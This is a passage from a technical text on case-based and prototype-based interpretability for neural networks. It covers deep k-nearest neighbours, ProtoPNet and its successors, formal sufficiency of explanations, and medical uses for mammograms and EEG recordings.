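The last two are alternatives because they can't both be true of the same farm. The semi-factual case could stop the farmer from wasting fertiliser and polluting the land.

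One method for tabular data looks for pairs of stored cases that have different outcomes but differ in at most two features. It finds such a pair close to the new case and copies the differing values into the new case. The resulting case may never have occurred, but the copied values come from real cases. The method needs only the network's predictions, not its internal numbers.

PIECE, a method for images, does need that access. When a network misreads an 8 as a 3, PIECE finds activations that would be unusual for an 8 and changes them, one at a time, to values typical of an 8. The first version that the network classifies as an 8 is the counterfactual, and the version just before it is a semi-factual. A generative network then turns the altered activations into a picture, so the user sees an artificial image rather than a stored case.

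A developer can check a counterfactual by running the altered input through the network, but can't use this method to check the claim that the network misread a 6 as a 0 because of three particular training images. Even for a counterfactual, the check only confirms what the network would predict. If farmers in the training data used more fertiliser in weeks with good weather, the network may have learned to link fertiliser with growth that the weather caused, and a farmer who follows the advice may not get 28 tons.

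### Deep k-nearest neighbours

In a twin system the cases can be irrelevant to the prediction, because the network never consults them. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, removed that possibility by letting the cases vote. Their method takes a network that somebody has already trained and changes only how it predicts:

1. Run every training example through the network and store the output of every layer.
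2. Run the new input through the network and, at each layer, find the 75 training examples with the most similar outputs.
3. For each possible label, count how many of these neighbours, over all the layers, have a different label.
4. Choose the label with the fewest neighbours against it.

With $\Omega_\lambda$ for the labels of the neighbours at layer $\lambda$, the count for input $x$ and label $j$ is

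$$\alpha(x,j)=\sum_{\lambda}\bigl|\{i\in\Omega_\lambda : i\neq j\}\bigr|$$

Retrieving similar training cases at every layer provides a check on the network's intermediate steps. Early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges and colours, and later ones to more abstract features. Suppose somebody has subtly altered a picture of a panda so that the network classifies it as a school bus. Its neighbours in the early layers may still be pandas, while those in the last layer are buses. An ordinary network would report only the label "school bus", but this method counts the panda neighbours as evidence against that label.

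This vote was about as accurate as the network alone. It was right on 99.1 percent of handwritten digits, compared with 99.2 percent for the network. The figures were 90.9 and 90.6 percent on photographs of house numbers, and 93.6 and 93.4 percent on traffic signs.

### Credibility

The number of disagreeing neighbours means little by itself, because even easy images have a few. Papernot and McDaniel therefore compare it with the counts for calibration examples, which are labelled images that the network did not train on. They used 750 of them for the digits. The credibility of a prediction is the share of calibration examples that had at least as many neighbours against their correct label. With $A$ for the set of calibration counts, the value for label $j$ is

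$$p_j(x)=\frac{\bigl|\{\alpha\in A : \alpha\ge\alpha(x,j)\}\bigr|}{|A|}$$

and the credibility is the value for the chosen label.

Suppose a network with four layers finds 300 neighbours for an image, and 30 of them disagree with the label "3". If 45 of the 750 calibration examples had 30 or more disagreeing neighbours, the credibility is 45/750, or 0.06. This is the share of calibration examples whose support for their correct label was at least this weak, not the probability that the image is a 3. A value this low means the training data may not be a good guide to this image.

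The method also computes a confidence, which is 1 minus the value for the second-best label. If that value is 0.01, the confidence is 0.99, although the credibility is only 0.06. The label "3" is then clearly the best of those available but still a poor fit. A network trained only on digits could give such a result for a photograph of a chair.

Papernot and McDaniel tested this on images that the networks had no way to classify properly. The table compares average credibility with the average probability that the network itself gave to its answer, both in percent:

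| Training images | Test images | Network's probability | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Letters in computer fonts | 33 | 6 |
| Handwritten digits | The same digits, rotated by 45 degrees | 31 | 9 |
| House numbers | Photographs of objects and animals | 52 | 15 |
| House numbers | The same numbers, rotated by 45 degrees | 33 | 18 |

Credibility was lower every time, as it should be. But the comparison somewhat favors credibility, because the two numbers are on different scales. Networks give nearly all familiar images a probability above 0.8, while credibility is often low for familiar images too. By definition, about 6 percent of ordinary images have support as weak as that of the "3" above. A fairer test would measure how well each number separates familiar from unfamiliar images.

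Papernot and McDaniel also used credibility to find mislabeled test images. They looked for images where the method gave high credibility to a label other than the official one, and found, among others, a handwritten 4 labeled 9 and a house number 5 labeled 1. The method is useful for this even if nobody relies on its predictions, because a person can settle each case by looking at the image.

### Neighbours as explanations

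Papernot and McDaniel illustrated how neighbours can explain a mistake, using a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football that a well-known network had classified as "basketball". Earlier researchers had attributed this to racial bias. The ten nearest training images in the predicted class showed seven black and three white basketball players, often with a ball in the air near the top of the picture. Papernot and McDaniel suspected that the ball had contributed, so they cropped it out of the Obama photograph. The prediction changed to "racket", and the new neighbours all showed white tennis players, mostly dressed in white on a green lawn.

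Cropping the image tested a hypothesis suggested by the neighbours. The result supports a role for the ball but doesn't rule out bias, as Papernot and McDaniel acknowledge. In this example, though, the neighbours came only from the last hidden layer and only from the class the network had already chosen. They didn't contribute to the prediction, so this was a post-hoc explanation much like a twin system's.

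When the neighbours do vote, they form a built-in explanation, since they determine the label. But 300 images are too many to look through, and showing only the ten nearest from the last layer would omit most of the votes. This would be especially misleading for the altered panda, whose neighbours in the last layer are all buses, while the evidence of a problem is in the early layers. A fairer display would show a few neighbours from each layer, along with the number of votes for and against the label.

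People can also correct a voting system directly. If someone finds that a stored case labelled 0 is really a 6 and changes the label, the case's vote changes without retraining. In a twin system, the same correction would change only the caption under the picture. In both systems the correction is incomplete, because the network's layers learned from the wrong label and still determine which cases count as similar.

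Papernot and McDaniel also presented the method as a defence against people who alter images to fool a network. But Sitawarin (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep k-Nearest Neighbor*, found that attacks designed for the method defeat it much more easily than the original tests suggested. High credibility is therefore not good evidence that an input is unaltered.

The main practical drawback is memory use. The system has to store the output of every layer for every training example, and the first layers in these experiments had tens of thousands of values. Storing a layer of 20,000 values for 60,000 images, at four bytes per value, takes 4.8 gigabytes, while the digit images themselves take up about 47 megabytes. A twin system based on COLE needs to store only one list of contributions per case, which had 128 numbers for the digits.

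### Do networks preserve their cases?

Both designs assume that a network's answer has something to do with the training cases that resemble the new input. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Preserve Case Structure?*, tested a precise version of this assumption. They started from case-based decision theory, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1995. According to this theory, people judge an action by how well it turned out in past cases, giving more weight to more relevant ones. With $r_i(a)$ for the result of action $a$ in case $i$, and $\omega_i(x)$ for the relevance of that case to the present situation $x$, the value of the action is

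$$U(x,a)=\sum_i \omega_i(x)\,r_i(a),\qquad \omega_i(x)\ge 0$$

Yan and colleagues took a trained network's internal vectors and fitted a linear model for each action, which predicts the action's results from those vectors. Ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit such a model, always allows its prediction to be rewritten as a weighted sum of the results in the training cases:

$$\hat Q(x,a)=\sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,r_i(a)$$

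This formula's close resemblance to the one from decision theory proves little, because least squares allows the weights $\alpha_i$ to be negative, and a negative weight can't represent relevance. It would be like an appraiser lowering the estimate for a house because a comparable one had sold for a high price.

The linear model's scores can also differ from the network's, so Yan and colleagues checked whether the two choose the same action. They proved that the choices must match if the linear model's highest score exceeds its score for every other action by more than twice the largest difference between the model's scores and the network's. This condition held for 95.5 percent of inputs in an electricity-market bidding task, 91.9 percent in a task based on census records and 79.9 percent in one about credit-card defaults.

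The first test of the method used artificial decisions generated from known cases with known relevance, so the recovered weights could be compared with the true ones. The correlation between them was 0.60. The method's list of the 30 most important cases shared about 17 cases with the correct list (an overlap score of 0.39). Influence functions, a standard way to estimate how much each training example affects a prediction, found only about 7 of the correct cases (a score of 0.12). The new method is clearly better, but even under these favourable conditions more than a third of the cases it named were wrong.

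The case-based interpretation failed on the electricity task. Yan and colleagues examined 250 inputs and found negative values among the weights for every input. They then compared the network with a separate model that decides by weighing past cases. The two chose the same bid 95.9 percent of the time, but for the most aggressive of the three bidding strategies, the correlation between the network's scores and the support from past cases was only 0.112.

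A system that decides from cases can thus agree with a network almost every time but evaluate the options quite differently. The same could be true of a twin that agrees with its network on 99 percent of inputs. Its retrieved cases may still be good evidence for the answer, but the agreement score doesn't show whether the network relied on them.

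## Image classification by comparison with stored parts

Deep k-nearest neighbours bases its predictions on stored cases, but it compares whole images, and one prediction can depend on hundreds of votes. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) built ProtoPNet (prototypical part network), which classifies a new image only by comparing parts of it with parts of training images. It might classify a bird as a sparrow because its head resembles that of one stored sparrow and its wing resembles that of another.

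The training data give only the species in each photograph, and the network finds useful parts, such as heads and wings, without anyone labelling them. Concept bottleneck models, by contrast, need labelled concepts.

### From a photograph to a score

Chen and colleagues mainly tested ProtoPNet on photographs of 200 bird species. It classifies a photograph as follows:

1. The convolutional layers of an ordinary image classifier turn the photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell holds a vector of between 128 and 512 numbers.
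2. ProtoPNet stores ten prototypes for each species, or 2,000 in total. Each prototype is a vector of the same length, and ProtoPNet calculates its squared distance $d^2$ from each of the 49 cells.
3. It converts every distance into a similarity score.
4. For each prototype, it keeps only the highest of the 49 scores. This measures how strongly the part appears anywhere in the picture.
5. For each species, it multiplies the 2,000 scores by that species' weights and adds them up. The species with the highest total is the answer.

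The formula for similarity is

$$s=\log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that stops the score from becoming infinite when the match is perfect. With $\varepsilon=0.0001$, a squared distance of 0.02 gives a score of about 3.9, one of 0.3 gives about 1.5, and a perfect match gives 9.2. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the head of a clay-coloured sparrow scored 3.954 against a stored head of its own species and 1.447 against the head of a Brewer's sparrow, which looks much the same to most people.

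In another example, ProtoPNet classified a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker. The best match for one of that species' prototypes was the bird's head, with a score of 6.499, and the best match for another was its wing, with 4.392. If both have a weight of 1, they add 10.891 points to the total for red-bellied woodpecker. ProtoPNet added the species' other prototypes in the same way, calculated totals for the other 199 species, and identified the bird correctly.

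The user sees a scoring sheet in which each row shows a patch from a training photograph, the matching place in the new photograph, the similarity score and the weight. To find the matching place, the software stretches the 7 by 7 grid of scores over the photograph as a heatmap and draws a box around the highest 5 percent of values.

The scoring sheet is a built-in explanation, because its scores and weights produce the answer. Deleting the head prototype lowers the woodpecker's total by exactly the points in that row.

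### Training in three stages

At first, the final weights are fixed. A prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other species. Training adjusts the convolutional layers and the prototypes together to reduce a loss with three parts:

$$\text{classification error}+\lambda_1\,\text{Clst}+\lambda_2\,\text{Sep}$$

$$\text{Clst}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{p\,\in\,\text{own species}}\ \min_{z}\|z-p\|^2,\qquad \text{Sep}=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{p\,\in\,\text{other species}}\ \min_{z}\|z-p\|^2$$

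Here $z$ runs over the cells of training image $i$. The first term, Clst, is small when every image has at least one cell close to a prototype of its own species. The second, Sep, is small when all of an image's cells are far from the prototypes of other species. Together the terms favour parts that are typical of one species and rare in the rest. A prototype for blue sky should therefore score badly on them, since there is sky behind many kinds of bird. Some background prototypes appear anyway, so Chen and colleagues remove any prototype whose nearest training patches come from a mixture of species.

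After this stage, a prototype is still only a point in latent space and may not correspond to any picture. An earlier system trained a second network to draw its prototypes, but the pictures were not realistic when the data were natural photographs. ProtoPNet instead moves each prototype onto the nearest cell from a training photograph of the same species, a step called projection. The patch on the scoring sheet then has exactly the vector the network uses in its calculation.

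Moving the prototypes could change some predictions. Chen and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, projection changes the score of each class by no more than

$$\Delta=m\log\bigl((1+\delta)(2-\delta)\bigr)$$

in the harmful direction, where $m$ is the number of prototypes per class and $\delta$, between 0 and 1, limits how far the prototypes move. A correct answer therefore stays the same if its lead over the next class is at least $2\Delta$. But $(1+\delta)(2-\delta)$ is never less than 2, so with ten prototypes per class the lead has to be at least 13.9 points, more than the woodpecker's head and wing contribute together. The theorem is reassuring only about very confident predictions.

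The last stage of training adjusts the final weights while the network and the prototypes stay fixed. A penalty pushes the negative weights towards zero, so the model relies less on arguments such as "this is a woodpecker because it doesn't look like a sparrow". Developers can repeat the three stages several times.

### What the prototypes cost in accuracy

Chen and colleagues compared ProtoPNet with the same networks without prototypes, using photographs cropped to the bird. These are the percentages of correct answers:

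| Network | Without prototypes | ProtoPNet |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 74.6 | 76.1 |
| VGG-19 | 75.1 | 78.0 |
| ResNet-34 | 82.3 | 79.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 81.5 | 78.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.5 | 80.2 |
| DenseNet-161 | 82.2 | 80.1 |

Prototypes raised the accuracy of the two VGG networks, the oldest designs here, and lowered that of the others by 0.3 to 3.5 points. The best plain network reached 82.3 percent and the best ProtoPNet 80.2, so someone free to choose any network would lose about two points by using prototypes.

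Adding up the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8 percent, close to the best image classifiers of the time. Combining networks usually raises accuracy with or without prototypes, so the right comparison would be with a combination of three plain networks. The combined model also has 30 prototypes per species for a user to look through.

In *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023) identified a flaw in how ProtoPNet's original code measured accuracy. Developers normally hold back some training images, called a validation set, to decide when to stop training, and use the test images only once, at the end. ProtoPNet's code had no validation set and let accuracy on the test images influence training, as did the code for many later variants. Carmichael and colleagues could not reproduce the published accuracies exactly, though they came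 close.

Nobody has established how much this inflated the results. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Nauta, Jutte and colleagues, 2020) reports that the DenseNet-121 version reached 78.3 percent instead of 80.2 when trained with the published code and settings. Several of the differences in the table are about that size. The results still suggest that prototypes reduce accuracy by only a few points, but they can't support a more exact estimate.

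### Patches that look alike only to the network

A row on the scoring sheet is useful if the network scores the two patches as similar because of the same features that make them look alike to the user. Two experiments in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) showed that the network can give a high similarity score to patches that look different to a person, and a low score to patches that look alike.

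In the first, they took a photograph that ProtoPNet classified correctly and a prototype that it matched to a sensible place, such as a head to a head. They then searched for pixel changes of at most 8 steps on a scale of 255 that would lower the match score there and raise it elsewhere. In one case, the stored head matched the bird's stomach with a higher score than the real head had received. A person can't see the changes, and ProtoPNet still named the right species in all the published examples.

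Later attempts to move any of the five best-matching prototypes in each of 200 photographs succeeded for 99.5 percent of the photographs with ResNet-18 and 93.0 percent with ResNet-34.

Noise like this doesn't occur by accident, so the experiment mostly matters where somebody might want to mislead the people checking a model. In the second experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues saved the training photographs of 100 randomly chosen species as low-quality JPEG files, which leaves faint traces of compression, and left the other 100 species' photographs unchanged. Similar differences could arise without an attacker if a hospital or museum collected its images from several sources.

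The ResNet-34 version then classified 82.1 percent of the test photographs correctly when photographs of the same species were compressed, but only 46.1 percent when none were. It had evidently learned to treat compression as a sign of the species. The scoring sheet did not reveal this, because it showed plausible patches of birds side by side. When Hoffmann and colleagues removed the compression from a photograph, the scores of its best-matching prototypes dropped sharply, and other prototypes often took their place.

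In both experiments, the scoring sheet accurately records the calculation. The stored vector was close to the vector for the stomach. Users are misled when they assume that the vector represents what they see in the patch, and the same problem arises with DeepProbLog's symbols.

One remedy for the first problem is adversarial training, which adds deliberately altered images to the training data. With ResNet-18, it reduced the success rate of the attack from 99.5 to 34.0 percent, but it also lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs from 75.8 to 56.3 percent, a loss few developers would accept.

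The problem with compression is much easier to fix. When Hoffmann and colleagues compressed a random half of the training images, regardless of species, the ResNet-34 version scored 77.7 percent on the original test photographs and 76.6 percent on compressed copies. The similarity scores also became steadier, though not completely stable. But this works only for disturbances that developers anticipate.

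Hoffmann and colleagues present their results as a call for caution and don't dispute that prototypes are generally useful. A plain network could have learned the same compression traces, and a post-hoc heatmap over the bird would probably not have revealed them either. ProtoPNet may be no worse than the alternative here, but people have more reason to believe its scoring sheet because the model actually uses it.

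### What lies outside the box

The boxes on the photographs are less reliable than the scores. The pixels that can affect a grid cell, called its receptive field, extend far beyond those directly beneath it. Carmichael and colleagues calculated that in most of the networks used for ProtoPNet, the receptive field of an average cell is the entire photograph. The smallest, for VGG-19, is about 70 percent of it. A box around 5 percent of the photograph therefore suggests much more precision than the network has.

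Stretching the grid over the photograph also assumes that the top-left cell describes the top-left corner, which the training does not guarantee. This is often roughly true, because the pixels near the centre of a receptive field usually have the most influence. Carmichael and colleagues rely on this when they shade their own heatmaps. But because it is only usually true, it is a weak basis for an explanation valued mainly for removing guesswork.

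PixPNet takes its cells from earlier layers of the network, where receptive fields are smaller, and shows the user the exact region that could have affected a match. A test of the heatmaps started from random noise and restored the photograph's pixels one at a time, beginning with those the heatmap marked as most important. If the heatmap is good, the prototype's original score should return after only a few pixels are restored. With one version of VGG-13, this took 13.0 percent of the pixels with PixPNet's heatmap and 84.1 percent with a heatmap made by stretching the grid of cells over the photograph.

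Smaller regions come at a price, as these results on uncropped photographs show:

| Network | Average receptive field (percent of the photograph) | Accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-13, cut at an early layer | 9.7 | 75.3 |
| VGG-16 | 52.5 | 79.8 |
| VGG-19 | 70.4 | 80.1 |
| ResNeXt | 100 | 81.8 |

Carmichael and colleagues consider PixPNet's accuracy competitive, and their figures come from training with a proper validation set. But only the first version has regions small enough to match what people would normally call parts of a bird, and it is over six points less accurate than the last version, whose regions cover about half the photograph.

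PixPNet also simplifies the scoring sheet. Each prototype affects only its own species' total, which is the unweighted sum of ten scores. In ProtoPNet, the full sheet for one species has 4,000 numbers, because each of the 2,000 prototypes has a score and a weight.

### Colour, shape or texture

Even a perfectly placed box does not show which property of the patch matters. If a prototype shows a white pelican's head, the network may be matching the white neck, the beak's orange color or its shape.

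Nauta and colleagues find out by altering the photograph. They make five copies, changing the hue in one, the saturation in another, and the contrast, shape or texture in the others. For shape, they bend the picture with a wave, and for texture, they smooth away fine detail. The importance of a property for one match is the resulting drop in similarity:

$$\phi=g-\hat g$$

where $g$ is the prototype's score on the original photograph and $\hat g$ its score on the altered copy at the same place. Averaging these drops over the training photographs, with more weight on those where the prototype matches well, gives a general description of the prototype. To keep the comparison fair, Nauta and colleagues adjusted the strength of each alteration until all five changed the network's vectors by the same average amount.

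The method found that hue mattered most, and shape hardly at all, for a prototype showing the webbed red feet of a water bird. Most people would guess that this prototype stands for webbed feet, but the photographs of other species that matched it well showed red feet, many without webbing. Another prototype, which appeared to be a red eye, also matched birds with black eyes because the network was responding to light and dark stripes around the eye.

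Nauta and colleagues' scores are post-hoc explanations of the model's built-in explanation, but they come from repeatable experiments on the model itself. The scores' main weakness is that the five properties overlap. For instance, smoothing away a bird's texture can also blur its outline.

*This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) introduced ProtoConcepts, a system that shows the user several training patches for each prototype. If the patches are all the same shade of blue but have different shapes, the user can infer that colour matters. Each prototype in ProtoConcepts is a ball in latent space, and every patch inside the ball gets the same similarity score, so any of them illustrates the prototype equally well. A developer could get a similar display by looking up the nearest neighbours of an ordinary prototype, but the network would still give each neighbour a different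 similarity score.

ProtoConcepts doesn't need projection because the patches inside each ball already provide the pictures. Its training rewards small balls that still contain several patches, and developers delete any ball that ends up empty. Ma and colleagues report accuracy similar to that of the original systems. The user still has to work out what the patches have in common, and two people could reach different conclusions.

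### Trees and shared prototypes

The choice of ten prototypes per species is arbitrary and produces redundant prototypes. Nauta and colleagues found 63 pairs of identical prototypes in their trained ProtoPNet and another 93 pairs that were nearly identical. Many species also share features, such as a black head, so it makes sense for them to share prototypes.

ProtoTree replaces the scoring sheet with a decision tree. At each branch, it checks whether the photograph contains a patch like a certain prototype and takes one of two paths depending on the result, until it reaches a species. A person can follow the whole path, including the points where the absence of a part counted as evidence. In Carmichael and colleagues' comparison, ProtoTree needed only 202 prototypes for the 200 bird species but reached 73.2 percent accuracy, compared with 80.2 for ProtoPNet. On photographs of 196 car models,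 it used a tenth of ProtoPNet's prototypes and reached 86.6 percent, compared with 87.4.

Each comparison matters more in a shorter explanation, but a high similarity score still doesn't guarantee that two patches look alike to a person. The survey *This looks like what?*, by Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025), reproduces a ProtoTree decision in which the matches scored between 0.960 and 0.993 out of 1, although several of the paired patches may look quite different.

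PIP-Net uses each number in a cell directly as the score for one prototype, instead of comparing the cell with stored vectors. The scores in a cell always add up to 1, so a cell that strongly matches one prototype can't strongly match another. PIP-Net also uses self-supervised training, which needs no labels, to bring its measure of similarity closer to a person's.

PIP-Net's final weights are never negative, and most are zero, so each class depends on a short list of prototypes. If none of them appears in an image, PIP-Net can decline to answer, whereas ProtoPNet always names one of its 200 species, even for a photograph of a chair. PIP-Net can't count how many times a prototype appears, because it records only the strongest match for each one. Its prototypes also have no names. Elhadri and colleagues acknowledge that these prototypes fit human intuition better but note that the user still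 has to supply their meaning.

### How many prototypes settle the answer

In practice, nobody reads a scoring sheet with thousands of entries, so the software shows the best matches, often ten. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, asked whether those matches are enough to determine the prediction. They illustrate the problem with an invented model that has five prototypes for two kinds of penguin:

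| Prototype | Score in the photograph | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back and white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal's beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Royal's yellow crests | 2 | 0 | 15 |

The totals are 47 for emperor and 115 for royal, so the answer is royal penguin. If the software shows only the best match, the explanation is that the photograph contains a royal penguin's beak, with a score of 8. A second photograph has scores of 6, 7, 1, 8 and 2. Its best match is the same beak with the same score, but the totals are 137 for emperor and 115 for royal, so the answer is emperor penguin. The best match alone therefore can't fully explain either answer.

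Soria and colleagues therefore look for a sufficient set, which they call an abductive latent explanation. In its simplest form, this is a list of the best matches and their scores, long enough that every image with the same list must get the same prediction. The method adds prototypes to the list in order of their scores, and after each one checks the worst case. It assumes that every unlisted prototype that favours a rival class scores as high as it could, which is the lowest score on the list, and that every other unlisted prototype scores 0. With $w_{jc}$ for the weight of prototype $j$ for the predicted class $c$, and $a^*_j$ for these worst-case scores, the list is sufficient if

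$$\sum_j (w_{jc}-w_{jk})\,a^*_j\ \ge\ 0\qquad\text{for every other class } k$$

For the first penguin, the royal's beak alone fails this test. The three prototypes that favour the emperor could each score up to 8, which would give the emperor 216 points and the royal 120. Adding the next match, the emperor's neck patch with a score of 3, is enough. All the other scores can now be at most 3, so even in the worst case the royal leads by 95 points to 81.

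The second item on the list is evidence for the wrong species. It belongs there because it limits everything below it. The photograph contains a clear royal penguin beak, and no sign of an emperor penguin with a strength above 3. A display of only supporting evidence would leave this out.

For real models, the lists are long. Soria and colleagues trained ProtoPNets on several collections of images and measured the average size of these sets:

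| Images | When the prediction was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Car models | 12 | 141 |
| Cat and dog breeds | 68 | 123 |
| Flowers | 194 | 526 |
| Bird species | 217 | 352 |

The average was below ten only for handwritten digits, at 8.8. Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all usual ProtoPNet explanations are misleading, in the sense that other images could fit them and get a different answer.

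This standard is strict because the worst case includes combinations of scores that real photographs may never produce, such as a penguin with a perfect royal beak and every feature of an emperor. The number of prototypes needed to separate real images could be much smaller. People also often find partial reasons useful, even when those reasons don't rule out every alternative. A display with ten matches for the predicted species, ten for the runner-up and both totals would not be sufficient in this formal sense, but it would be much harder to misread than ten matches alone.

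Still, the results show how much of the calculation a short display can leave out. They also suggest that an unusually long list could serve as a warning, since predictions that need one are more likely to be wrong.

The length also depends heavily on the system's design. *Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to other systems and compared them on the bird species. ProtoPool shares its prototypes between species, and TesNet compares the directions of vectors instead of the distances between them.

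| System | Accuracy (percent) | Average size of a sufficient set |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 83.9 | 314 |
| ProtoPool | 82.5 | 67 |
| TesNet | 86.8 | 58 |
| PIP-Net | 82.7 | 18 |

PIP-Net's sets are small because so few of its weights are nonzero. A patient person could check a set of eighteen prototypes, and PIP-Net was only about one point less accurate than ProtoPNet. However, the size varies a lot between photographs, and PIP-Net's average for flowers was 103 prototypes with the best method. For explanations that are both short and complete, a sparse final layer seems to be a better starting point than one in which every prototype can affect every species.

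### Why few people use them

Elhadri and colleagues reviewed 53 papers on networks of this kind, published in leading conferences and journals between 2019 and 2025. In a version of the review revised in 2026, they conclude that these networks have not become a competitive alternative to post-hoc explanation and that people are less likely to use them than opaque models. They consider the quality and number of prototypes the main obstacle. Prototypes may show background, mix several features or duplicate each other, and nobody knows how to choose the right number in advance.

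Training a prototype network involves several stages and many settings to tune, takes longer than training a plain network, and can be unstable. Retraining from a different random start can produce different prototypes, which is awkward for an organisation that has already shown the old ones to its users. Researchers also disagree about how to measure the quality of explanations, so it is hard to tell whether a new variant is an improvement.

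The survey is better evidence about research than about use, because Elhadri and colleagues counted papers that cite ProtoPNet and did not ask companies or hospitals which systems they use. Of the 53 papers, 42 deal with images, and most of those involve telling similar species or vehicle models apart. The number of new papers rose until 2023 and then fell. The survey lists proposed solutions for most of the technical problems but no paper that addresses safety and use in practice.

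Recent work is starting to reduce some of the limits. Prototype learning normally needs many labelled examples, but *ProtoSSL* (Song, Sethi and colleagues, 2026) learned prototypes from unlabelled heart recordings and then assigned them to new tasks with as few as 256 labelled recordings.

Prototypes also let people correct a model in a way that a plain network doesn't. In ProtoPDebug, users mark the prototypes that show something irrelevant, and further training steers the network away from them. Users could remove a prototype of blue sky this way, because anyone can see that the sky is not part of the bird. They could not have fixed the problem with the JPEG files, where every patch showed a bird and the fault was invisible. User feedback can also make a model less accurate if people reject a feature that looks odd to them but distinguishes the species.

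## Prototype networks in medical diagnosis

Doctors often judge a scan by comparing it with others they have seen, so diagnosis is an obvious use for networks like ProtoPNet. It is also harder than identifying birds because medical datasets are small, the important details are subtle, and a prototype of irrelevant background could contribute to a wrong decision about a patient. Alina Barnett and Cynthia Rudin of Duke University, working with doctors, built one such system for mammograms and another for recordings of brain activity.

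### Training with radiologists' markings

IAIA-BL (Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues, 2021) is a system meant to help radiologists decide whether a breast lesion needs a biopsy. A probability of cancer alone is little use for this, because doctors recommend a biopsy for any lesion with more than a 2 percent chance of being malignant. Predictions of 5 and 95 percent therefore lead to the same action. For this reason, IAIA-BL first classifies the lesion's margin, a feature radiologists already use. A margin can be circumscribed (sharply defined), indistinct (blurred) or spiculated (with thin spikes running into the surrounding tissue, a warning sign of cancer).

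The team's first model, an ordinary ProtoPNet, was accurate on new images, but some of its prototypes for spiculated margins showed healthy tissue. ProtoPNet's training doesn't direct it to the lesion. The team couldn't easily get many more mammograms, so a radiologist marked the relevant part of the margin in 30 training images. Other training images had only a box around the lesion.

The markings enter the training through an extra term in the loss. For each marked image $x_i$, a mask $m_i$ is 0 on the pixels the radiologist marked and 1 everywhere else. With $A_p(x_i)$ for the heatmap showing where prototype $p$ matches the image, the extra term is

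$$\sum_i\Bigl(\sum_{p\,\in\,\text{own type}}\|m_i\odot A_p(x_i)\|+\sum_{p\,\in\,\text{other types}}\|A_p(x_i)\|\Bigr)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two grids pixel by pixel. If the lesion is spiculated, a spiculated prototype adds to the loss only when it matches something outside the marked area. A circumscribed prototype adds to the loss wherever it matches. For images with only a box, the mask penalises matches outside the box.

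IAIA-BL also scores a match differently. ProtoPNet keeps only the best-matching cell in the grid, but a margin runs all the way round a lesion, so IAIA-BL averages the best 9 of 196 cells. After the team removed duplicates, 11 prototypes remained. Their similarity scores produce a score for each margin type, and a short formula turns these three scores into a probability of cancer:

$$P(\text{malignant})=\sigma\!\left(\frac{-16\,c-10\,n+6\,s-155}{100}\right)$$

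Here $c$, $n$ and $s$ are the scores for circumscribed, indistinct and spiculated, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. An invented lesion with scores of −10, −5 and 30 would have a 91 percent probability of being malignant. With scores of 20, −5 and −10, the probability would be under 1 percent.

The team fitted this formula last, with the rest of the network fixed, so that the cancer labels couldn't alter the margin scores. As with other concept bottlenecks, the scores may still contain information beyond the margin.

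### Results on mammograms

The dataset contained 1,136 images from 484 patients at Duke. The team left out two margin types, which reduced the set to 516 images, and kept 78 of these for testing. IAIA-BL classified 83 percent of the test margins correctly, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 75 to 92 percent.

The table compares it with an ordinary ProtoPNet and an opaque network, VGG-16, whose heatmaps came from Grad-CAM. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen image of the right type gets a higher score than one of another type, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The other two rows give the share of a heatmap's strongest 5 percent of pixels that falls in the right place.

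| | IAIA-BL | ProtoPNet | VGG-16 with Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC for margin type | 0.951 | 0.911 | 0.947 |
| Strongest pixels inside the lesion (percent) | 94 | 51 | 45 |
| Strongest pixels on the marked part of the margin (percent) | 41 | 24 | 21 |

The markings evidently kept the prototypes on the lesion without reducing accuracy. That is a good result from 30 marked images, although more than half of the strongest pixels still missed the part of the margin that mattered. The comparison also favours IAIA-BL, because its training penalised exactly what the last two rows measure, and the other networks did not receive the markings. As with ProtoPNet, a heatmap in the right place doesn't prove that the network responds to the spikes.

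For malignancy, IAIA-BL had an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.87 for a VGG-16 that could use the whole image and 0.91 for radiologists' estimates. With only 75 test images, the confidence intervals overlap, so a larger test could easily give a different order.

One radiologist supplied all the margin labels. IAIA-BL's predictions matched those labels more closely than radiologists in earlier studies matched each other, but this was partly because it had learned one expert's habits. Barnett and colleagues left a test with doctors for future work.

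### Matching recordings of brain activity

*Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced ProtoPMed-EEG, which did get such a test. The model classifies electroencephalograms (EEGs), which record the brain's electrical activity, from intensive care patients as seizures, one of four other potentially harmful patterns, or "other". The data were 50,697 recordings, each 50 seconds long, from 2,711 patients at Massachusetts General Hospital.

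Experts often disagree about these patterns. On average, any two of the 124 people who labelled the recordings agreed only 52 percent of the time. The majority vote counted as the correct label. Many neurologists think the patterns form a continuum, so the system has two kinds of prototype. Thirty prototypes represent a single class, with five for each class, and 15 represent the borderline between two classes, with one for every possible pair. Each prototype is a complete recording, chosen from those with at least 20 expert votes.

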